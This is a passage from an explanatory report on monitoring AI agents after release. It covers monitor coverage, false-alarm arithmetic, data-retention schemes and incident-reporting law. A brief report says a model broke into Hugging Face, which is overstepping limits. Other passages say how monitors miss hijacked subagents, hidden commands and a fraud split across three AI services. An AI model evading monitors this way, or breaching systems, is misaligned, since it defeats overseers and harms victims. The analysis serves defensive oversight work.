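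Zha and colleagues also report that 31% of their scanner's 27,123 findings involve chains of tools, but they warn against reading this figure as prevalence. Most of the 27,123 findings are unconfirmed.

The prevalence estimates describe what is available in a registry, and nobody has published a comparable figure for what happens in use. The 4% figure weights every possible pair equally, but people choose skills that are useful together. Someone who installs a skill for reading email may be especially likely to want one for sending it, so the share of risky pairs on real machines could be well above 4%. It could also be lower if most people install only a few well-known skills. To turn either estimate into a rate of harm, researchers would need to know which skills people install together, how often their agents use them in the same task and how often those agents encounter hostile content.

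## Whether monitoring can see a harmful combination in time

A company that hosts agents could learn much about how they combine capabilities from its own records, which would show the skills that customers install together, the skills an agent uses in the same task, and the hostile content it reads during that task. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting such records while a released system is in use and checking them for harm. If it works well, an untested combination is much less dangerous, because the company can stop it the first time it occurs or at least prevent it from happening again. But the monitor has to detect the whole combination and react before the harm is done.

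### What a monitor can see

Monitors differ in how much activity they examine at once:

| The monitor examines | Combinations it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Few, unless the last step gives the harm away | The earlier steps that make the action harmful |
| One trajectory | Tools and steps in one agent's task | Other agents' work and later sessions |
| One account | Several agents or sessions of one customer | Work split among customers |
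| Many accounts | Work split among one company's customers | Anything done through other companies |
| Traffic between companies | Chains across users, tools and models | Little in principle, but nobody holds these records |

A monitor that sees only a command to send a file can't tell whether the file is a lunch menu or a summary of salaries that the agent read two steps earlier. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitors typically recognised 65% to 85% of harmful tasks when agents operated a computer. They did worse on these tasks than on ordinary malicious prompts, probably because a single low-level action, such as a click, carries little context.

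Letting a monitor read a few steps at once may not be enough. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared monitors on 72 recorded tasks, 38 of which ended in a violation. A monitor that checked each step separately for dangerous patterns caught 44.7% of the violations, often too late, because it could react only when the agent called the dangerous tool. A language model that read three steps at a time caught 57.9%, but it also flagged 47.1% of the safe tasks. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model reads the whole trajectory instead.

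The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code falls between these levels. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it evaluates one action at a time, using the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls as context. If an agent writes a command into a file and then runs the file, the classifier evaluates the command itself. This should catch the trick Zha and colleagues found, in which a forbidden command hidden in a file gets past a tool's own check.

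Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool results from this classifier so that neither the agent's arguments nor a hostile web page can influence its decisions. But without them, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got its information. For example, if the agent tries to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a query or made it up.

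Monitoring needs a further check when one agent delegates work to others. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. It runs the classifier again on the subagent's full history when the results come back, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

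Other misuse is visible only across sessions or accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without looking for abnormal patterns in a customer's traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the examples of people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or coordinate from several accounts. Both companies conclude that checking each interaction separately is not enough.

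### Three providers and one fraud

Combinations that run through several companies are the hardest to see. Suppose that a criminal wants a firm to pay a false invoice, and uses an agent that divides the work among three AI services:

1. The first service finds out from the firm's public website who handles its payments. Sales staff ask for this kind of thing every day.
2. The second writes a polite letter telling the firm that one of its suppliers has changed banks, as real suppliers sometimes do.
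3. The third, an email assistant, sends the letter on Monday morning.

None of the three services has a good reason to refuse. Even a perfect monitor of the second service's activity would find only a business letter.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared view could help. Suppose three services each handle 50,000 such requests a day, every one about a different firm out of a million, and five requests at each service belong to frauds against the same five firms. A reviewer at any one service would have to read about 10,000 requests to find one that belongs to a fraud. If the services compared their lists, they could look for firms that appear on all three the same day. About 125 firms would do so by chance (5% × 5% × 5% of a million), along with the five targets, so one match in 26 would be a fraud.

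This is optimistic. A genuine supplier might also look up a firm's staff before writing to them, which would make innocent matches more common. A careful criminal could leave the firm's name out of the first two requests. The services would also have to share their customers' requests with each other.

Existing arrangements between AI companies are much narrower. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement among the Forum's six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but these categories do not include ordinary customer traffic. The sharing follows rules that protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. According to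 Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, plans to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The exchange could help against the second fraud, once somebody has worked out how the first was done. It would do little against the first, because none of the three services has a finding to share.

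### A monitor for a harness that keeps changing

Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that monitoring within one company's agent can catch combinations that tests miss. They found 43 pairs of updates to an agent's memory, instructions and tools that were safe separately but unsafe together.

They illustrate the problem with a bank account. One update to the agent's instructions adds Bob to the group of people who may use the company's accounts. A separate update to its memory adds an account at a particular bank. Bob can use that account only if both updates are made, because the first gives him permission and the second adds the account.

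In the real cases, the updates came from existing methods for self-improving agents. Zhang and colleagues tested the updates separately and together. They also examined the agent's tool calls and the changes in the test environment to confirm that the combination caused the violation.

The 14% failure rate on the banking tasks came from 157 eligible pairs. Another benchmark had a rate of 1.5% among 1,243 pairs, and a third had two failures among only 11 pairs. All the banking tasks were variations on a single request to calculate a refund, and used one memory update, one new tool and nine changes to the instructions. The 14% rate is therefore weak evidence about banking agents in general, and Zhang and colleagues state that they did not set out to estimate how common such failures are.

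Their monitor keeps a map of which items might affect each other. Like Spera's hypergraph, the map can link three or more items at once. When an update arrives, the monitor searches only the part of the map near the changed item and proposes new groups that include it. A small language model discards implausible groups. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items have come into use. Once every member of a group is in use, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

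Zhang and colleagues compared this with checking every action and with two methods that test updates before the agent uses them:

| Method | Failures that remained, out of 43 | Share of actions checked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the whole harness after each update | 12 | None | 77 to 138 seconds |
| Test only the behaviour an update seems likely to affect | 14 | None | 17 to 34 seconds |
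| Check every action | 1 | 100% | 81 to 140 seconds |
| Check when a mapped group is in use | 3 | 20% to 34% | 20 to 33 seconds |

The monitor stopped 40 of the 43 failures (93%), while the better of the two testing methods stopped 31. Unlike the tests, the monitor is running whenever a real task brings two items together. Having the monitor look at a wider part of the map didn't help. On the banking tasks, this raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48% but caught no more failures.

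The 93% figure probably won't hold in practice, because the part of the monitor that judged whether an action was safe used the same criterion that the benchmark used to define failures. A company that monitors real agents has no such criterion. The result mainly shows that the monitor looks at the right moments. It doesn't show how often a real checker would recognise the harm.

Zhang and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate. The agents completed 55% to 63% of tasks with the monitor running, slightly more than when every action was checked. But the researchers give no completion rate for the same combinations without a monitor, so readers can't tell how many tasks failed because of false alarms.

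### Monitoring agents that are not yet reliable

A monitor can also fail because the agent makes so many ordinary mistakes that a serious one doesn't stand out. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an early-stage system for auditing company accounts. The system processed 220 sets of invented documents, 100 of which contained one planted error, such as a total that did not add up.

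The system had two known faults, both in the connections between stages. One stage treated every document as an invoice, even bank statements, because the system correctly identified each document's type at the start but didn't pass it on. Another stage was supposed to compare documents with each other but received nothing to compare.

The monitors raised 10,453 findings, and 10,057 of them came from the monitor that detected the invoice problem. The findings looked the same for sets with planted errors as for clean sets, because the faults affected every set in the same way.

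Boston and colleagues then triaged the findings, using fixed rules to rate each one's severity so that people would see only the important ones. The rules sent 243 findings to a person, but 220 of those came from a mistake in the test software, which had counted hidden system files as documents. The remaining 23 came from a monitor that compared runs with each other, and would have been easy to miss among the 10,000 other findings.

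Triage cut the reading by a factor of 43 but revealed none of the planted errors, and nothing suggests that it made the review more accurate. Boston and colleagues still recommend monitoring early because it shows which connections to repair first. That seems right for faults that affect every run. Harm from an unusual combination of skills is more like the planted errors, and a company may have to fix the common faults before it can see the rare ones. However, this was one artificial system, and its faults hid the errors unusually well.

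### Ten harmful sessions in ten million

When agents rarely cause harm, even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor flags 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 or 10 harmful sessions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 10,000 is real. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, reviewing them all takes more than 8,000 hours. A company with 10 million sessions a day would need about 1,000 full-time reviewers.

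This is the base-rate problem, and it would be almost as bad if the monitor caught every harmful session. For half the alerts to be real, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. To show that a monitor achieves that rate, the company would have to run it on about 3 million harmless sessions without one false alarm.

A company can do much better by adding a second check or monitoring only the sessions where harm is most likely. In the table, the second check is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently of it. The riskiest 1% of sessions, perhaps those that combine private data with an outside connection, contain nine of the ten harmful ones.

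| Method | Alerts for people to read | Harmful sessions among them |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor on all sessions | 100,000 | 9 or 10 |
| A second check of every alert | 1,000 | 9 |
| One monitor on the riskiest 1% of sessions | 1,000 | 8 or 9 |
| A second check, on the riskiest 1% only | 18 | 8 |

With both measures, one person could read the alerts in a morning. But each additional check filters out some real cases, and the second check's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the first's when both use the same transcript.

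Claude Code's classifier shows the size of this loss. In Anthropic's tests, its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flagged, lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test, so the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. At the final measured rates, the classifier would raise 40,000 false alarms across the 10 million sessions and catch about eight of the ten harmful ones.

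These rates also apply to single actions, and a session may contain many actions. At 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

Anthropic can tolerate this because most of these alerts never go to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way to do the task. The system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. This wouldn't work when the company suspects that five accounts are jointly preparing a fraud, because its main options then are to investigate or to suspend customers who may be innocent.

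Human review also works less well when real cases are rare. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and one request for permission contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Investigators who know they are looking for misuse would probably do better than programmers in the middle of a task, but they may well start to dismiss alarms automatically if they read thousands of false ones for each real one.

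*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that operators decide in advance how many false alarms and misses they will accept, and recalibrate their monitors at regular intervals and whenever the model changes. Misses are harder to count than false alarms, which reviewers see, because a harmful session that nobody flagged looks like a harmless one.

For this reason, a small number of detected incidents is weak evidence of safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A company may report more crashes because its cars drive further, so the count means little without the distance. Severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that one system is safer than another. For agents, a company would need to know how many sessions used a risky combination, as well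 as how many ended badly.

### Alerts that come after the harm

Zhang and colleagues' monitor and Claude Code's classifier both check an action before it takes effect, so they can prevent harm. But they have to decide within seconds, using the information available at that point. Monitors that look at more activity usually take longer.

OpenAI described a monitor of this slower kind in August 2026, for use in its own research. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which read the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this monitor surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That could take an hour in all, while an agent tricked into forwarding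 ten emails finishes in seconds. OpenAI's later 35-second halt shortens only the last part of that hour.

Some trajectories give earlier warning. One monitor in *SafetyDrift* estimates how risk builds up over a task and raises an alarm at the first mild signs, typically three or four steps before the violation. This would help with an agent that gradually gathers access it doesn't need, but less with one that takes two entirely normal steps and does the damage on the third.

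A harmful pattern across accounts may not exist until several pieces are in place, and by then some victims may already have lost money. Monitoring across accounts is therefore better at preventing later cases than the first. The problem may also get worse. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that current oversight methods are likely to weaken and that newer ones are not yet ready to compensate.

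### Computing costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, though the amount varies a lot from job to job. At that rate, a company spending $10 million a month running agents would pay about $2 million more. The estimate comes from training and evaluation inside OpenAI, so the cost of monitoring customers' agents could be quite different.

A company can save money by monitoring only the work it considers risky, but it can then miss harm in work it wrongly considers safe. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and did not cover every training run that used tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. In the table above, monitoring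 only the riskiest 1% of sessions would similarly miss one of the ten harmful ones.

### Customers who want no records kept

Many businesses will use a model only under zero data retention, which means the developer discards each request and reply after analysing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal reasons to insist on this. But once Monday's session has been discarded, a monitor can't connect it with Thursday's.

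Anthropic first responded by requiring data retention. According to Anthropic, from 9 June 2026 organisations with zero-retention arrangements had to accept new terms for its most capable models. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept their data. The new retention period was 30 days, which is long enough to link activity a few days apart but too short to link the steps of an attack if they are two months apart.

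Many regulated customers found this hard to accept, so in September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It lets the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then find staff to handle them.

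Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases during the autumn and to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. Until then, Anthropic would not have the long-term records it considers necessary for those customers. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its zero-retention agreements. These results could reveal an account that triggers many warnings, but not a plan whose parts each look harmless, because such a plan triggers none.

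OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also leaves the content with the customer or encrypts it with the customer's keys. The main difference is that OpenAI receives a limited signal about the type of activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. This matters because an alert that goes only to the customer is useful to a bank whose password has been stolen, but a customer who is deliberately misusing the model will ignore it.

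OpenAI had not made the technical details public when it previewed the system in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Neither company explained in its announcement how it would connect events recorded in different customers' storage. Without a way to do that, these schemes can reveal combinations within one large customer's activity but not those that span several customers.

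### Records that nobody kept

Investigators can't always reconstruct what an agent did. The web page it read or its memory may have changed, and the same model may act differently when they run the task again. The company therefore has to decide what to record before it knows which sessions will matter.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for each part of an agent, including its models and filters, so that investigators can see which part contributed to an incident. Developers would keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation required them. Because the logs may contain personal information, an incident report could include an edited version. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) also calls for logging as much as possible of what the model read at each step, along with the source of any outside data, and discusses keeping logs for at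 least six months.

A complete record of what agents read can take a lot of storage. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and reads an average of 100,000 tokens at each. At four bytes per token, the record of that task takes 40 megabytes, and 10 million such tasks a day would take 400 terabytes. Most of the text at each step repeats the step before, so saving only what is new might reduce the daily total to about 8 terabytes. The record must also be hard to alter, especially if the agent has access to the machine that stores it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* leaves for further research the question of how to reduce the volume while protecting the record from tampering.

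### Models that no developer observes

All of this assumes that a developer or a host can observe the model in use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer can't observe copies running on other people's computers. A careful company can still monitor its own copy, and a cloud provider might notice unusual activity on the machines it rents out, but a criminal with their own hardware can run the model without a monitor.

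The remaining places to monitor are the outside systems the agent uses, such as skill registries, websites, email services and banks. In the invoice fraud, the criminal could have an open-weight model find the firm's payment staff and write the letter. No AI company would then have a record of either task, so there would be no lists to compare. The email service would see one ordinary letter about a change of bank, and the bank that receives the payment might be the first company with a reason to be suspicious.

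## Who must watch after release, and who can stop it

A bank can freeze a suspicious payment, but it can't switch off the agent that requested it or withdraw the skill that misled the agent. To stop a harmful combination, someone needs a duty to look for it, enough information to recognise it and the power to change at least one of its parts. As of December 2026, the law gives most of the duties to the companies that train models, but those companies often know little about what their customers connect to the models.

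### European rules for models

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the products that companies build with them. The strictest model rules apply to the most capable ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

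A voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to comply with the Act. By mid-2026 it had 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Meta still has to obey the Act but can choose another way to do so.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer must update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

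These duties apply even if the model led to the harm only indirectly, so they can cover harm that several companies' products cause together. But the deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved. To reduce the risk that the developer never finds out, the Code requires it to check sources such as police reports, news and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems.

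Developers must also monitor their models after release. If a developer sells its own agent, it has to monitor the model as part of that agent. For agents that other companies build, the Code lists possible methods, such as collecting users' feedback and watching public forums, and largely lets the developer choose among them. If the risk is no longer acceptable under criteria that the developer itself writes, the developer must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

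### European rules for high-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems come closer to covering the agents people use, because they apply to the provider, the company that puts the finished system on the market. Under the reporting rule, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must tell the national market surveillance authority about a serious incident within 15 days, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days in the gravest cases, such as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

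Article 73 took effect in August 2026 but has practically nothing to apply to yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The postponed rules will apply from December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

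Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new skill would count as such a change, especially if a customer installs it.

It is also unclear which agents will count as high-risk, because this depends largely on intended use and a general agent has many possible uses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses. In an earlier study, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

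### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

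California's definition is narrow. It mainly covers catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Under the Act, harm from a model combined with other software counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model materially contributed to it.

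New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that because both states' laws target large developers, they may not cover highly capable agents from smaller companies.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Harm from several companies' products |
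|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model developer to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Covered, even if the model contributed only indirectly |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority | 2 to 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply | Covered if the provider's system probably contributed |
| California | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk | Catastrophes covered only if the model materially contributed |
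| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | Only the model developer reports |

None of these rules requires a report from a company that only makes tools or skills.

### When a new integration triggers a reassessment

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* turns the European and Californian duties into company procedures. OpenAI commits to reassessing a model covered by the EU rules if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples of such grounds are further training that materially changes what the model can do, a serious incident, and a change in the model's use or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk.

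OpenAI would therefore have to reassess the model if it added an email connector to ChatGPT that materially increased the risk. If a start-up connected the same model to email in its own product, the third example would not clearly apply. OpenAI might still have to reassess the model, since the list of examples is not complete, but it would first have to learn what the start-up had done.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so a pair of skills that leaked one company's files would rarely qualify.

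Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first exception works poorly for agents, because a model can stay the same while strangers publish thousands of new skills for it. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating its test results as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use.

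### One missed visit and three companies

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. A home-care agency uses an agent to plan its nurses' visits. Company A trained the model and runs it on its own servers. Company B built the harness and sells the finished agent. Company C publishes a free, open-source skill that merges duplicate records, and the agency has installed it.

Two of the agency's patients are named Maria Rossi. C's skill treats their records as duplicates and merges them. A's model then finds two visits to the same person on one morning and cancels the second. B's harness allows this without human approval, because staff can normally rebook a cancelled visit. One of the women doesn't get her insulin and ends up in hospital.

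Assume that A has signed the Code and that its model is one of those with systemic risk. In December 2026 the position would be roughly this:

| | What it can see | Its duty to report under AI law | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care agency | The missed visit, and the merged record if it looks | None yet | Its own use of the agent or the skill |
| Company A | A request to plan visits, if it keeps records | To the AI Office, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved | B's access to the model, or the model itself |
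| Company B | The whole sequence, if it keeps logs | None yet | The skill in its customers' agents, or cancellations without approval |
| Company C | Nothing, unless somebody complains | None | New downloads of the skill |

Health care or data protection laws may require the agency to report the missed visit, but to authorities that don't supervise AI. California's law would probably not apply even if this happened there, because one patient in hospital is far from a catastrophe and nobody has lost control of the model.

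Only A has a clear duty to report, but A is poorly placed to notice the problem because the cancellation looks correct given the information its model received. If B has a zero-retention agreement, A may not have a record of the cancellation.

Suppose the agency discovers the missed visit on day 2 and tells B on day 9. B traces it to the merged records on day 20 and tells A on day 30. A then has until day 45 to report. If 500 agencies use the same combination, and each misses one visit every 1,000 days because of it, about 22 more patients will miss a visit in those 45 days.

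If Article 73 applied, B would have to report by day 17, because the deadline is counted from when the provider or its customer becomes aware of the incident. B could send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority would have to act by day 24. These deadlines would be an improvement, but they would apply only if B's agent counted as high-risk, and it is debatable whether planning home visits would qualify.

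B might also avoid the duty. If the agency repurposed a general agent for a high-risk use, the agency could legally become the provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, B would then have to supply documentation and technical access and disclose known limitations. B would not have to do this if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. A small care agency would then be responsible for an agent that it didn't build and may not understand.

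### Powers over the parts

A, B and C can each act only on their own part of the system, although the harm comes from the combination. B has the most precise remedy, because it can require a nurse to approve any cancellation that involves medication, without affecting anything else. A can cut off B's access to the model, but this would stop visit planning for all of B's customers, including those who never installed the skill, and might cause more missed visits than it prevented. C can remove the skill from the registry, but installed copies may go on merging records, including in other companies' harnesses.

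Authorities have similar difficulties because A and B are separate companies. The AI Office would supervise A's model, and a national authority would usually supervise B's agent. The Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office control over both only when the same company or group made them (with some exceptions) or when the agent is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The national authority and the Commission can each order a withdrawal or recall in some circumstances. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, authorities can sometimes also have third parties restrict access to a system. The Act explicitly requires the national authority to respond after a serious incident with a high-risk system. If the incident involves a general-purpose model, the Commission decides whether to respond.

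Neither authority has much power over C. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act treats companies that make agents' tools as neither model providers nor system providers, and relies on contracts to make them share information. From December 2027 the provider of a high-risk system will need a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools, but the Digital Omnibus exempts free, open-source tools such as C's skill.

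In cases like this one, a reporting duty would be most useful if it applied to the company that runs the harness, here B. B can see what each part did and change the agent quickly, and it could also warn A, C and the registry. A duty on every harness company would burden small firms, though limiting it to serious harm would keep the number of reports down.

### What regulators see between reports

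Incident reports reach the authorities only after something has gone wrong and somebody has connected it to AI. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators otherwise have little view of agents in use. Most of the information that the AI Act requires reaches them before a product goes on the market, and developers can generally meet the duty to update it with periodic reports. A report that is accurate when a company sends it may not cover the tools that customers connect a month later.

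They call the underlying difficulty the "many-hands problem": several companies shape what an agent does, and none has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. Under the Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, but the customer has only limited duties to do so. The provider also depends on information from the model's developer, which the Act doesn't require the developer to supply in enough detail.

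As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report. This could help if ten countries each received one report about a merged patient record and no other body saw all ten. It would not help with incidents that no company had to report.

They would also like regulators to keep monitoring how agents behave. That would be harder, because customers' records are private and regulators are short of staff. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, only some of whom worked on safety or enforcement. It offered senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while METR, which evaluates AI models, offered technical staff $200,000 to $340,000. If a single service handles ten million tasks a day, an office of that size can't read even a small share of them. It could more realistically collect statistics,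 such as which tools agents use together and how often companies block them, and ask for details when a figure changes sharply.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A could at least switch off its model, because the model runs on A's servers. If A had published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, A could not disable the downloaded copies or force their owners to install a safer version. The owners could also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

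An authority can order A to stop distributing the model and ask websites to remove it, which makes it harder to find but leaves existing copies intact. If 100,000 people download the weights and 99% of them delete their copies on request, 1,000 copies remain, and any one of them can be used to make more. Car recalls work fairly well because most owners want safe brakes and can't duplicate a car at home, but a criminal has no reason to give up a useful model and can copy it in minutes.

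The Code reflects this only in part. It suggests that developers could stage access by not publishing the weights at first. Its requirements to protect a model from theft end once the weights are public, which makes sense because anyone can then download them. Less sensibly, the Code's safety chapter defines post-market monitoring as ending when the developer retires the model from the market. Use of a hosted model normally ends then too, but downloaded copies can remain in use for years. Even when nobody can recall a model, it may be possible to stop a particular combination. In the home-care case, B could still update its harness to require approval for cancellations.

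### Proposals to slow development

If safeguards can't keep up with agents that combine capabilities, one response is to slow the development of stronger models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposed legislation to slow development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

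The wait would give evaluators time to find faults in a model before it influenced its successor. It would affect combinations only indirectly, because customers could keep connecting new skills to existing models. But if stronger models arrived less often, testers and regulators would have more time to study how people use each one. For example, the travel company's 42-day rollout would fit within a 60-day wait.

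David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A company with billions in revenue can easily afford resident evaluators and repeated assessments, but a smaller rival might not. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and their companies could benefit from rules that kept competitors out.

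That is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies write the details, and to exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier. It is a weaker objection to the wait itself, which would first delay the companies with the strongest models. A rule may also still be necessary even if a company stands to benefit from it.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits want to go much further. In November 2026 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. If the suit succeeded, it could stop stronger models from making combinations more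 dangerous, but it might not affect the models already in use, which would continue to gain new tools.

Governments have so far agreed on much less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

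Shared alerts could help because a developer that learned of a problem combination could warn others whose models might make the same mistake. In the home-care case, A might be a signatory and could pass on such a warning, but only after B told it about the two Maria Rossis.
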